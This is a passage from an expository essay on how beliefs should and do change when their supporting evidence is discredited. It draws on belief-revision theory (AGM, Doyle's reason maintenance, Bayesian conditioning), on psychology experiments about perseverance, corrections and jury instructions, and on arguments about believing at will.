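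Gärdenfors took this to show that an entrenchment ordering already contains information about reasons, so a separate record of them may be unnecessary. He discussed the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's definition, which says that one belief is a reason for another if removing the first also removes the second. Doyle objects that this definition fails when a belief has more than one reason. Karen's belief that she is good at science rests on her physics grades and, until the mix-up, on the report. Removing either one alone leaves the belief in place, so by Spohn's definition neither is a reason for it.

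In practice, you can rank the two sentences about Oscar only if you know why you expect him to be wearing a hat. A person who has forgotten why she believes something lacks the information to construct this ordering, and the AGM model doesn't specify how to recover that information or how the ordering should change as she learns more.

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that no theory can work unless it considers the arguments that support a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. In one of their examples, something looks red to you, so you believe that it is red. Then you learn that it is under red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. This undercuts your belief but is consistent with the object being red. In the AGM model, a person who receives information consistent with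 everything she believes adds it and gives nothing up. So if you had no earlier opinion about the lighting, you would go on believing that the object is red.

### Keeping a record of reasons

Doyle's reason maintenance system (RMS) stores these connections explicitly. It contains nodes, which can stand for beliefs, and reasons, which link them. A node is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if it does not. A node can be out without the system accepting its denial. Each reason consists of a list of nodes that must be in, a list of nodes that must be out, and the node it supports. When every node on the first list is in and every node on the second is out, the supported node must be in.

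The second list allows the system to hold a belief by default. Karen's reason for thinking that the scores are hers has nothing in its first list and "the office mixed up the names" in its second, so she accepts the scores as hers until she accepts that there was a mix-up. A basic belief, such as her memory of her grades, has a reason with both lists empty. Her beliefs could then look like this:

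| Belief | Reasons stored for it | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are mine | No sign of a mix-up | Out |
| I am musical | The scores are mine | Out |
| I have little talent for history | The scores are mine | Out |
| I am good at science | (1) The scores are mine; (2) good physics grades | In |
| The history course was easy | Little talent for history, and good history grades | Out |
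| I was lazy about music | I am musical, and bad music grades | Out |
| I should take more music | I am musical | Out |

The news adds one node, "the office mixed up the names". The system then recalculates which nodes have valid reasons, and the change spreads down the table. Deleting a reason starts the same process. To contract by a belief directly, the program deletes every reason stored for it.

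Each belief must also trace back to basic beliefs or defaults without going in a circle. This requirement handles Karen's beliefs about her talent and her laziness, which caused trouble under Harman's Get Back Principle. RMS may store each as a reason for the other, but once the report is gone, each has only the other as support, so both go out.

Karen might also have a second reason to think she is musical. In one version, a music teacher who has never seen the report hears her play and praises her. The stored reason mentions only the teacher's praise, so the belief stays in after the news. In the other version, the report says that musical students with her pattern of scores usually find a certain rhythm exercise easy. She tries the exercise, finds it easy, and takes this as evidence that she is musical. This reason has two nodes in its first list, "I found the exercise easy" and "the scores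 are mine". When the second node goes out, the reason is no longer valid, and Karen loses the belief even though she still remembers finding the exercise easy. If she had carelessly stored the exercise as evidence on its own, the belief would have survived.

Even correct records do not always determine a single answer. Suppose Karen has also stored two rules for explaining good grades: the course was easy unless she has a talent for the subject, and she has a talent for the subject unless the course was easy. Before the news, the report implied that she had little talent for history, so the course must have been easy. Without the report, RMS can accept either that the course was easy or that Karen is good at history. Doyle designed the program to choose the set of nodes closest to the current one, although it only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow. The closest set is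 the one in which the course was still easy. So a rule for changing as little as possible would keep a belief that Karen formed only because of the report, and would not restore the good opinion of her work in history that the report displaced.

### What it costs to keep reasons

Gärdenfors thought the effort of keeping such records far outweighed the benefits. "It is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", he wrote in 1990. He argued that people rarely have to withdraw the justification for a belief, and that nearly all beliefs formed on good grounds will stay justified.

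Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not compared this work with the work the alternative requires. If none of the reasons has anything in its second list, the time RMS needs for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and is usually much less. Default reasons can make the time grow exponentially, but revision by entrenchment can also take exponential time, even if the ordering never changes. If the ordering contains all the information in the reasons, as Gärdenfors hoped, it has to change whenever they do, and keeping it up to date should take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

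This is a good answer about computation, but it mostly doesn't address Gärdenfors's point about benefits. Keeping reasons for every belief takes effort, and people benefit only when someone discredits one of their sources, so the value of the record depends on how often that happens. A historian who works with forged documents has more use for such a record than someone remembering the way to the station. Doyle mentions a later system that compromises by recording reasons but consulting them only when it is convenient. He also points out that a system can record reasons without having to drop every belief that lacks one.

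Gärdenfors and Doyle both left open how the two approaches are related mathematically. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (del Val, 1994) showed that they are equivalent. This weakens the idea that one can express rational changes of belief that the other can't. The two still aren't equally easy to use, because an entrenchment ordering that treats Karen's exercise correctly must somehow encode that the exercise counted only because of the report.

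### Whether a lost episode leaves a gap

Instead of keeping reasons for her beliefs, a person could keep a history of everything she has learned and recalculate her beliefs without the discredited item. This history can get very long, so Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, works out when she can drop the earliest item without losing anything. The paper uses a richer model of belief, in which a person ranks possible situations from most to least believable and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. Under a rule called lexicographic revision, when she learns something, she moves every situation in which it is true above every situation in which it is false, and uses the earlier ranking only to order the situations within each group.

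Suppose someone with no opinions about Karen learns first that she is musical, and then that she is both musical and scientific. The second item implies the first, so dropping the first would leave his present beliefs unchanged. It would, however, alter how he responds to later news, which the counterfactual standard also covers. If he later learns that Karen is *not* scientific, he will still believe she is musical, because the first item made it more plausible to him that she is only musical than that she is neither. Without that item, he would find the two equally plausible and have no opinion about whether she is musical.

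With a history of only two items, the first is redundant in just four cases: it is a contradiction, a logical truth, equivalent to the second item, or equivalent to the second item's denial. For example, in the last case, learning that Karen is musical and then that she is not leaves the same ranking as learning only that she is not.

With a longer history, an item can be redundant even if no later item implies it. Suppose he learns that Karen is musical, then that she is scientific, and then that she is either both or neither. The last two items are enough to rank all four combinations of the two traits without ties, so the first is redundant. In general, the first item is redundant if knowing which later items are true and which are false would always settle whether it is true.

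Checking for redundancy is coNP-complete, even with two items, so no known method is fast in every case, although Liberatore notes that modern solvers can often handle large problems of this type. Histories that mix different rules for revising beliefs are probably harder still. Liberatore (2025), in *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions*, attributes the difference to how hard it is to find out which of two situations ranks higher, which is easy after a series of lexicographic revisions but hard under several other rules.

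These results assume that each later item is independent of the earlier ones. If a later item repeats an earlier report that Karen has a talent for music, the earlier report is redundant, and removing it won't change anyone's beliefs. That is correct if the two reports were independent, but if the same testing office supplied both, both must be removed.

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, also examines which states of belief a person can reach by learning alone. No series of revisions can produce complete ignorance, in which every situation ranks equally, because each revision adds a belief. Contraction can, because it removes beliefs. Lexicographic revision is even more limited, because once it has ranked one situation above another, it can reverse their order but can never rank them equally again. Someone who started with no opinion about Karen's musical talent, and who could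 change his mind only in this way, could come to believe that she is unmusical but could not return to having no opinion.

### Subtracting evidence from a credence

Rankings do not show how *much* confidence Karen should lose, for which she needs credences. The standard rule for updating them is conditioning. On learning E, a person changes her credence in any claim A to her old credence in A given E:

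Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A given E) = Cr_old(A and E) / Cr_old(E)

This makes her certain of E, because her credence in E given E is 1. She can never lose that certainty by conditioning again, because conditioning only rules out possibilities and never restores them. If she now learns F, her credence in E becomes Cr(E and F)/Cr(F). Since her credence that E is false is 0, Cr(E and F) equals Cr(F), and her credence in E stays at 1.

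Whether Karen can revise her beliefs by conditioning depends on what she treated as certain when she read the report. If it was "my scores in music were high", conditioning can't make her give that up once she hears of the mix-up. If it was only "a report with my name on it shows high scores in music", she can stay certain of that and condition on the further fact that the names were confused. Conditioning can handle discredited evidence as long as the person was certain only of something that is still true and gave some credence to a mix-up from the start.

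Conditioning is easiest to follow in terms of odds. To update on a piece of evidence, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Karen began with even odds, 1:1, that she is musical. The report has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes the odds to 4:1. A second piece of evidence has a ratio of 2, which takes them to 8:1, a credence of 8/9. If she then withdraws the report, the answer depends on what the second piece of evidence was:

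| Evidence counted | Second item is the teacher's independent praise | Second item is the exercise that the report made relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1:1, credence 1/2 | 1:1, credence 1/2 |
| Report only | 4:1, credence 4/5 | 4:1, credence 4/5 |
| Report and second item | 8:1, credence 8/9 | 8:1, credence 8/9 |
| Second item only | 2:1, credence 2/3 | 1:1, credence 1/2 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. The teacher's praise keeps its ratio of 2 without the report, so Karen's credence should fall to 2/3. The exercise was evidence only for students with those scores, so without the report its ratio is 1 and her credence should return to 1/2.

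Someone who remembers only the figure 8/9 can't tell which of these is right. Remembering the report's ratio of 4 as well doesn't help, because dividing 8:1 by 4 gives 2:1, which is correct for the teacher and wrong for the exercise. Karen needs to know what the second item would be worth without the first. If she has many items, and any of them might affect what the others are worth, she could need a separate figure for every combination, or 1,024 figures for ten items. In practice, most pieces of evidence affect each other less than that, but this is the same burden of keeping track that Gärdenfors complained about.

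Pollock and Gillies measure support differently. For them, an argument is only as strong as its weakest part, and a conclusion is as well supported as the strongest undefeated argument for it. If the report provides a stronger argument than the teacher's praise, the praise adds nothing until the report is withdrawn, after which the praise alone determines how much support is left. This makes withdrawal simpler, but it also means that ten independent witnesses support a conclusion no more strongly than the best of them would alone.

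### Losing a certainty

Forgetting evidence is a more serious problem for conditioning than having it discredited, because a person who forgets may have no new fact to condition on. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius published the best-known example in 2003. You are travelling to Shangri-La, and the guardians toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you go by the mountains and keep your memory of the journey. If it lands tails, you go by the sea, and when you arrive the guardians replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. You know these rules in advance.

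In Arntzenius's Shangri-La example, a fair coin sends you through the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If you come by sea, your memory of the trip is replaced on arrival with a memory of mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads. When you see the mountains on the way, your credence in heads is 1. Nobody changes your memory when you arrive, but you would now seem to remember mountains whichever way you had come, so the memory is no longer evidence about the coin. Arntzenius concluded that your credence in heads should drop to 1/2. Conditioning can't produce that drop, because it never lowers a credence of 1.

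The figure depends on how reliably the device erases memories. If the guardians' device worked only one time in four, you would be four times as likely to remember mountains if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails, so your credence in heads should be 4/5.

Some philosophers would not accept the drop. Schwarz, in a talk called *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, used the story to separate two readings of David Hume's maxim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. The maxim could mean the evidence he has now or the evidence he had earlier. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue that a person's evidence does not depend only on her present state. He knows, for example, that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but he doesn't remember the event. On this view, a person can reason from a fact she has retained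 about the past and need not always infer it from how things seem to her now.

A blog post, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, takes the opposite view, that Arntzenius's cases need no departure from conditioning. You can reach 1/2 by conditioning your credences from before the coin toss on what you know in Shangri-La. But this skips the credence you had on the road, whereas the standard rule updates your most recent credence.

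Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, repairs the rule to handle lost information. His Generalized Conditionalization requires a person's credences at any two times to agree once each set is conditioned on whatever she was certain of only at the other time. This is ordinary conditioning if she has only gained certainties. If she has only lost them, her new credences, conditioned on what she lost, must equal her old ones.

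Comparing your credences on arrival in Shangri-La with those you had before the toss shows that your credence in heads should again be 1/2. You knew from the start that you would arrive seeming to remember mountains, so you have no new certainty that bears on the coin. Comparing your credences on arrival with those you had on the road requires only that you would be certain of heads if you were certain that you had come by the mountains, which is true whatever your credence in heads is now.

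The same limitation explains why Karen can't work back from 8/9. Suppose she forgets the report and remembers only the second piece of evidence. Titelbaum's rule requires that her new credence, conditioned on the report, be 8/9. A new credence of 2/3 meets that requirement if the second piece of evidence was the teacher's praise, and 1/2 meets it if it was the exercise. To choose between 2/3 and 1/2, she has to go back to what she would have thought of that evidence before she saw the report. If the report is discredited instead of forgotten, she needs that earlier starting point even more, because she can't usefully condition her present credences on something she now knows to be false.

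### Whether an ideal believer would lose information

Titelbaum's rule keeps a person's credences consistent after she has lost information, but it doesn't determine whether losing the information was itself irrational. Hedden's view, known as time-slice rationality, is that only a person's present state counts, so the loss couldn't be irrational. *Don’t Stop Believing* (Carr 2015) argues against this view and cites McGrath's account of retained beliefs as an example of one.

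In one of Carr's cases, a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He involuntarily loses all trace of the study and stays as confident as before. On the time-slice view he is perfectly rational, because nothing is wrong with his present state. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality. Losing the evidence involuntarily doesn't excuse him, because cognitive biases are involuntary too. In another case, a woman's beliefs are coherent at every moment but change at random from minute to minute. Asked where she is from, she answers Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Even people who hesitate to call her irrational should agree that she is doing worse than someone with stable beliefs.

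In *Continuing on*, Titelbaum (2015) suggests that this kind of instability is bad because reasoning takes time, and a person can't finish a line of thought if the beliefs she started from change along the way without new evidence.

Carr's principle, that people should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence, does not require Karen to keep believing in her musical talent. She still knows what the report said, whereas the man lost the study, and she has learned something more about whose scores the report contained. Ordinary forgetting is much harder to reconcile with the principle, but Carr doesn't defend the strictest version of it, and discusses rules that would let a person lose a little information when that is the only way to gain a lot. Such rules might permit forgetting sources, if that leaves room to learn more. Forgetting what the exercise had to do with the report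 does Karen no harm as long as nobody questions the scores, but once the office admits its mistake, she will no longer know whether to settle on 2/3 or 1/2.

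## What happens when people are told their evidence was false

By the counterfactual standard, news of the mix-up should remove all of the report's influence on Karen. Debriefing experiments, in which researchers admit that evidence they supplied was false, test whether people's beliefs change that much. Because the researchers write the evidence, they can give two groups opposite versions. If the debriefing worked completely, both groups would then have the same beliefs on average. Any remaining difference measures the influence of evidence that both groups now know to be worthless.

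### Suicide notes and firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested a situation close to Karen's in two experiments. All 204 participants were female, and 144 of them were undergraduates while the other 60 were still at high school. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then later explained that they had assigned these results at random. Participants accepted this, but those who had supposedly succeeded still rated their own ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those who had supposedly failed. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their opinions of the participants. Vanity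 can't be the whole explanation, because the observers were not judging themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether the same thing happens to general beliefs in which people have little personal interest. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw the answers each had supposedly given on a test of willingness to take risks. For half the students the successful firefighter took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. All 60 wrote a page explaining the connection between willingness to take risks and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the connection, that other students had read the opposite, and that the experimenters didn't know which was true. Another ten students read nothing about which firefighter had succeeded.

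For one measure, the students estimated what percentage of risky answers they would expect from successful firefighters and from unsuccessful ones. The score is the first percentage minus the second, so a positive score means the student associates risk-taking with success. A second experiment, with 60 students in six groups of ten, left out the written explanation for some groups.

| Group | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
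|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained, no debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Experiment 1: explained, then debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Experiment 2: explained, then debriefed | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefed | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

The ten comparison students in the first experiment averaged 25.5, so people tend to think risk-taking helps a little even without evidence from the experimenters.

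In the first experiment, 57 per cent of the gap survived the debriefing. On a score that combined all three measures, the gap shrank too little to rule out chance. In the second experiment, 67 per cent of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation and 48 per cent among those who had not. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten or twenty people. They also depend on the measure. When students predicted whether four new trainees would succeed, 73 per cent of the gap remained among those who had written an explanation and only 15 per cent among those who had not.

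Anderson and colleagues think that the explanations made the beliefs persist. A student who reads that the risk-taker succeeded may picture him rescuing a family from a fire while a timid colleague stands by. That scene doesn't depend on the case history, so it makes the connection between risk-taking and success seem just as likely after the case history has been discredited. In terms of Doyle's reason maintenance system, the student has stored a new reason for the belief, and the original evidence isn't among its conditions. In the first experiment, students who wrote down a general principle to explain the connection kept more of their belief than students who merely restated the two cases. The second experiment found a weaker relationship in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

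The second experiment had no group that wrote an explanation and skipped the debriefing, so it can't rule out that writing the explanation made the belief stronger from the start without making it harder to remove. Either way, students who had explained the evidence believed more of it at the end.

The students seem to have understood the debriefing. In interviews afterwards they described it accurately, and none suspected that it was untrue. They felt that the connection they had read about was the right one and that the invented cases had little to do with it. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker told the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". In this experiment, at least, the students didn't keep their beliefs because they distrusted whoever corrected them, as Johnson worried people might. Anderson and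 colleagues allow that some students may have had good grounds for their opinion, if the cases reminded them of something relevant they already knew. But the two groups reached opposite conclusions, so they can't both have been right.

Anderson and Ross found the effect in an earlier study that used the same materials but did not ask students to state an opinion before the debriefing. So the students were probably not just trying to be consistent with an earlier answer.

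### A gap in the story

Outside the laboratory, a correction is more likely to concern one detail of a longer account. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said there were cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, which is a different measure from the one in the firefighter experiments. Many of their answers still relied on the paint and gas. A reader could say, if asked, that the closet was empty and still blame the paint when asked about the smoke. Psychologists use the term continued influence effect when misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have received and accepted a correction.

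Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on misinformation just as often when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. An older theory held that people draw conclusions from a false detail before the correction arrives, then fail to find and change them all. If this were the main problem, an immediate correction should have worked better, because there would have been fewer conclusions to change.

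Participants kept using the false detail when it supplied a cause for the fire, but not when the account mentioned it only in passing or when they had encountered it in an unrelated task. In further experiments, a correction that offered another plausible cause reduced this reliance more than one that only denied the original. This suggests that people keep relying on the paint after a bare denial because they still want to know what started the fire and have no other explanation. Evidence of arson, for example, would give them one.

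Without the report, Karen has a similar gap, because she can no longer explain her bad grades in music. If her teacher can tell her that he marked everyone harshly that year, she may find it easier to stop believing that she is a lazy musician. But a false explanation would only replace one unsupported belief with another, and often nobody knows the real cause.

People may also forget the correction, or fail to think of it when it matters. Someone who has heard ten times that the warehouse was full of paint, and once that it wasn't, may later remember only the paint. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined the results of many such experiments and found that corrections were less effective when people had encountered the misinformation several times before the correction, or when the correction came after a delay.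 Poor memory could explain both findings, though repetition may also make a claim more convincing. Poor recall can't explain the firefighter results, because those students could still describe the debriefing when they kept their opinions.

### Retractions with nothing to remember

These experiments leave unclear how far a perfectly rational person's belief should have fallen, and whether people have special trouble with retractions or respond too weakly to new information of any kind. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) designed an experiment with coloured balls to answer both questions.

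The computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue. It then draws balls from the box one at a time, putting each one back. Participants see each ball's colour but not whether it was the truth ball, and after each draw they state how likely it is that the truth ball is yellow. After the first two draws, the computer either draws another ball or picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. If it was a noise ball, its colour is no evidence of the truth ball's colour, so the announcement works as a retraction.

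If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. Each yellow draw therefore multiplies the odds on yellow by 1.5, and each blue draw divides them by 1.5. This gives an exact answer for any sequence:

| What the participant has seen | Correct credence that the truth ball is yellow |
|---|---|
| Yellow | 60% |
| Yellow, blue | 50% |
| Yellow, blue, then news that the blue ball was noise | 60% |
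| Yellow, blue, yellow | 60% |

Someone who sees a yellow ball and a blue ball, then learns that the blue one was noise, should be as confident as someone who saw only the yellow ball. Researchers can check directly whether people meet this counterfactual standard, because other participants in the experiment saw only the yellow ball. The first person should also be as confident as someone who saw a second yellow ball instead of being told about the noise, since either should raise their credence from 50 to 60 per cent. This second comparison tests whether people respond differently to a retraction than to equivalent new evidence.

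People's answers failed both tests. On average, a new ball moved their credences by 7.4 percentage points, while an equally informative retraction moved them about half as much, 3.7 points. After a retraction, their credences were still 3.2 points away from those of people who had never seen the retracted ball. On a log-odds scale, which allows for credences near 0 or 1 having less room to move, retractions moved credences about 55 per cent less than new evidence did. *Learning versus Unlearning*, a 2021 working paper on the project, put this shortfall at about one third. The larger estimate comes from the final version, which adds experiments from 2024.

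Of the project's 1,212 participants, 366 did the basic version described here. Gonçalves and colleagues ran this version on one online platform in 2020 and on another in 2024, with very similar results. The effect was at least as strong among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain it.

It matters that the ball to check was chosen at random. If the computer had revealed only noise balls, each announcement would also have made the remaining draws more likely to be the truth ball, and a perfectly rational participant could have seemed to cling to old evidence. This could explain some earlier findings of continued influence.

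The experiment also rules out several familiar explanations. All the draws stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them, and nobody had a reason to prefer yellow to blue. Asking for credences only at the end of a round made no difference, so people were not defending answers they had already given. People did show confirmation bias, giving more weight to evidence that supported their current opinion, when they saw new balls, but they responded less to a retraction when it supported their opinion.

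Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that retractions are harder to think about. The colour of a ball is direct evidence about the colour of the truth ball. To learn anything from the news that a ball was noise, participants have to combine it with the ball's colour and work out what to think without that ball. People took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer to respond to retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more varied. They also responded less to the next ball after a retraction.

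When the retracted ball was the most recent one, the shortfall was smaller, at about 35 to 40 per cent compared with new evidence. A participant can then go back to her previous answer. If an earlier ball is retracted, she has to judge a set of evidence that she has never considered on its own. Karen's task is harder because her pieces of evidence, unlike the draws, can affect one another's value. Even with the balls, people corrected their beliefs only about halfway, and an extra message telling them that a noise ball was uninformative and to ignore it did not help significantly.

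### Evidence that jurors must ignore

When a jury hears evidence that the rules exclude, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it, and many lawyers doubt that they can. Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) collects some of the metaphors judges have used for this problem, including a bell that can't be unrung and a skunk in the jury box that jurors can't help smelling.

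Researchers study this with mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and give a verdict. Some hear inadmissible evidence, and some of those are then told to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably pushed verdicts in the direction it suggested, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect.

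Telling jurors to disregard evidence can reduce its effect without eliminating it. Sklansky reviewed 33 published studies and concluded that such instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. In one study, three of four mock juries disregarded news reports about the case and the fourth relied on them. In another, the instruction seemed to work completely for jurors who deliberated together, but only partly for those who decided alone. Several studies found no benefit, and in a few the instruction backfired. Karam, Warner and colleagues (2009) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but not when it was unusual.

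Some psychologists explain the failures with the "story model", in which jurors fit the evidence into a story and interpret each new item in light of it. To remove one item, jurors would then have to find everything it had influenced, much as Karen has to trace how the report affected her opinion of the history course. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new witnesses appear, so it isn't obvious why they can't also revise them to leave evidence out.

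These studies are weaker evidence about discredited beliefs than they appear, because inadmissible evidence is often true. If the police illegally record a suspect confessing, the judge may exclude the recording to protect the suspect's rights, but a juror who has heard it still has a good reason to think him guilty. In a study by Kassin and Sommers, which is on Sklansky's list, jurors disregarded a wiretap when the judge called it unreliable, but did so less consistently when he said the police had obtained it illegally. The jurors who still relied on the illegal wiretap may have been able to give up discredited evidence but unwilling to acquit someone they had good reason to think guilty.

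### How much of the belief usually remains

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a better idea of the typical size of these effects. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, examined 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found that corrections moderately reduced belief in it. The correlation, r, was 0.35, where 0 means no difference between groups and values further from 0 mean larger differences. For two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If you picked one corrected and one uncorrected person at random, the uncorrected one would believe the misinformation more strongly about 70 times in 100.

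Walter and Tukachinsky estimated how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining effect was r = 0.05 (reported as −0.05 because of how they coded the data), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a corrected person would lean further towards the misinformation than someone free of its influence about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if no influence remained. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

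This average is far lower than the firefighter experiments would suggest. To encourage perseverance, Anderson and colleagues had every student in their first experiment explain the false evidence, and none of their debriefings offered a replacement explanation. Their figures show how much of a belief can survive when conditions favour it. The average of 0.05 is a better guide to what happens after an ordinary correction, although it mixes studies with different procedures. The results of the ball experiment are closer to this average than they seem. People made only about half the change they should have, but each ball had moved their beliefs so little that about three percentage points of the effect remained.

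Corrections also work much better on misinformation invented for a study than on misinformation already in circulation. Walter and Murphy found an r of 0.48 for the first kind and 0.14 for the second. The effect was weaker for politics (0.15) and marketing (0.18) than for health (0.27). Someone who has believed a political rumour for years has probably heard it from several people and connected it with other opinions. She may keep believing it after a fact-check because the fact-check addressed only one of her reasons.

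Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work for scientific misinformation. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler and colleagues criticised a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had pooled several kinds of study, including work on belief perseverance, debunking and continued influence. An average over such different procedures may not describe any one of them well.

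Little evidence suggests that corrections usually strengthen false beliefs. A well-known 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which people who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq believed more strongly that the weapons existed. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, later studies have mostly failed to reproduce this effect.

If people on average keep a little of a belief, everyone may keep a trace of it, or most may drop it while a few keep it whole. Most of these studies report only group averages, which can't distinguish the two. The ball experiment gives some evidence for the first possibility, at least for simple retractions. About 70 per cent of participants responded less to retractions than to new evidence. The effect ranged from slight to strong, with no sign of separate groups who ignored retractions or handled them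 perfectly. But each person gave too few answers for the experiment to measure the effect precisely in individuals.

### What makes a correction work better

In their original experiments, Ross and colleagues told some participants only that their scores were random. Others got a "process" debriefing, which also explained how impressions can outlive the evidence for them. This was generally enough to remove participants' false impressions of their own ability. A student who has heard only that her score was random can still think of other reasons why she must be good with people. The process debriefing may work because it tells her that people tend to come up with such reasons to explain a false result, which gives her grounds to doubt them too. For Karen, this would mean hearing about the mix-up and also being warned that her theory about the easy history course probably grew out of the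 report.

Warning people before they encounter misinformation seems to be less effective than correcting it afterwards. Walter and Murphy found an r of 0.16 for forewarnings and 0.38 for rebuttals. Corrections that appealed to coherence did best, at 0.55, which fits Johnson and Seifert's finding that people need something to replace a discredited cause. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, so Karen should find the news more convincing from the testing office than from a friend who has heard about the mix-up.

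Gonçalves and colleagues recommend correcting errors quickly and, where possible, giving people direct evidence about the question. A new aptitude test would probably change Karen's mind more than the news that the old scores weren't hers. The test would give her new evidence about her talent rather than simply undoing the report's effect, and it might show that she is musical after all. When no such evidence is available, a retraction is the only option.

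Steblay and colleagues found that giving jurors a reason for the ruling may help. The type of reason probably matters, because in one study on Sklansky's list, jurors ignored a previous conviction only when the judge gave *no* legal explanation. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara, 2024) tested every combination of four ways to help mock jurors: making them suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to disregarding it, and asking them to advise future jurors. Using all four together worked best.

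They then compared four groups of jurors in the same fictional murder trial. One group never heard the inadmissible evidence. The other three heard it, one without any objection, one with the usual instruction to disregard it, and one with both the instruction and the full package. The package produced significantly lower conviction rates than the comparison conditions. If that includes the jurors who never heard the evidence, the package overcorrected, because jurors who had put the evidence out of their minds would have convicted as often as those who never heard it.

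## Why judging that a belief should go may not remove it

The students in the firefighter experiments accepted the debriefing but still thought they were right about firefighters, so they saw no reason to change their minds. Suppose Karen goes further. She accepts that the scores were someone else's, looks for other support for her belief that she is musical, finds none, and concludes that she should not hold it. A week later a friend asks whether she is any good at music, and she finds herself thinking that she is.

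Philosophers have offered several reasons why a second-order judgement like Karen's might not remove the belief. Most of these philosophers were trying to explain why nobody can adopt a belief just by deciding to, so their reasons may not apply to dropping one.

### Believing at will

Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973) gives the best-known argument that no one can believe something at will. Williams thought that people can't blush at will only because of how human bodies happen to work, but that believing at will is impossible for anyone because beliefs aim at truth. If you could acquire a belief at will, you could acquire it whether or not it was true. But if you knew you had acquired it that way, you couldn't regard it as your belief, because that means taking it to be true.

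*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, finds two arguments in this passage. The first is that nobody who is fully aware of what they are doing could choose to believe something regardless of whether it is true. The second is that if you can believe at will, you must be able to know that you can, so you must sometimes be able to recognise a particular belief as one you chose. But once you recognise a belief as chosen, you can't go on taking it to be true. The handout questions whether you need to recognise particular cases, since you know that you can forget things even though you can't name a fact you still can't recall. A defender of Williams could reply that forgetting isn't an action, and that people normally know what they are doing when they act.

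Jonathan Bennett invented a community, Credam, to show that Williams's argument fails. A Credamite occasionally thinks that some belief would be good to have, wills himself to have it, and immediately forgets doing so. He can do this only with beliefs that he already thought had some evidence in their favour. If someone later tells him what he did, he either rejects the news or loses the belief. Every Credamite knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs this way, but he can never identify one among his present beliefs. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) accepts this as a successful reply to Williams's argument, although she agrees with Williams's conclusion.

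Williams's point about what happens afterwards does not apply to dropping a belief. If Karen could drop hers at will, she would then have no opinion, and she could say without contradiction, "I used to think I was musical, and I stopped because I decided to." She would have trouble only if she tried to will herself to believe that she is *un*musical, because she would then have to regard that as true.

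The point about the moment of decision applies better, since Karen still believes she is musical when she decides to drop the belief. But she wants to drop it because nothing she knows indicates that it is true, so she isn't ignoring the truth. Williams's argument is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to lose a well-supported belief because it makes her unhappy. The argument doesn't explain why Karen still has her belief.

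### Asking whether to believe something

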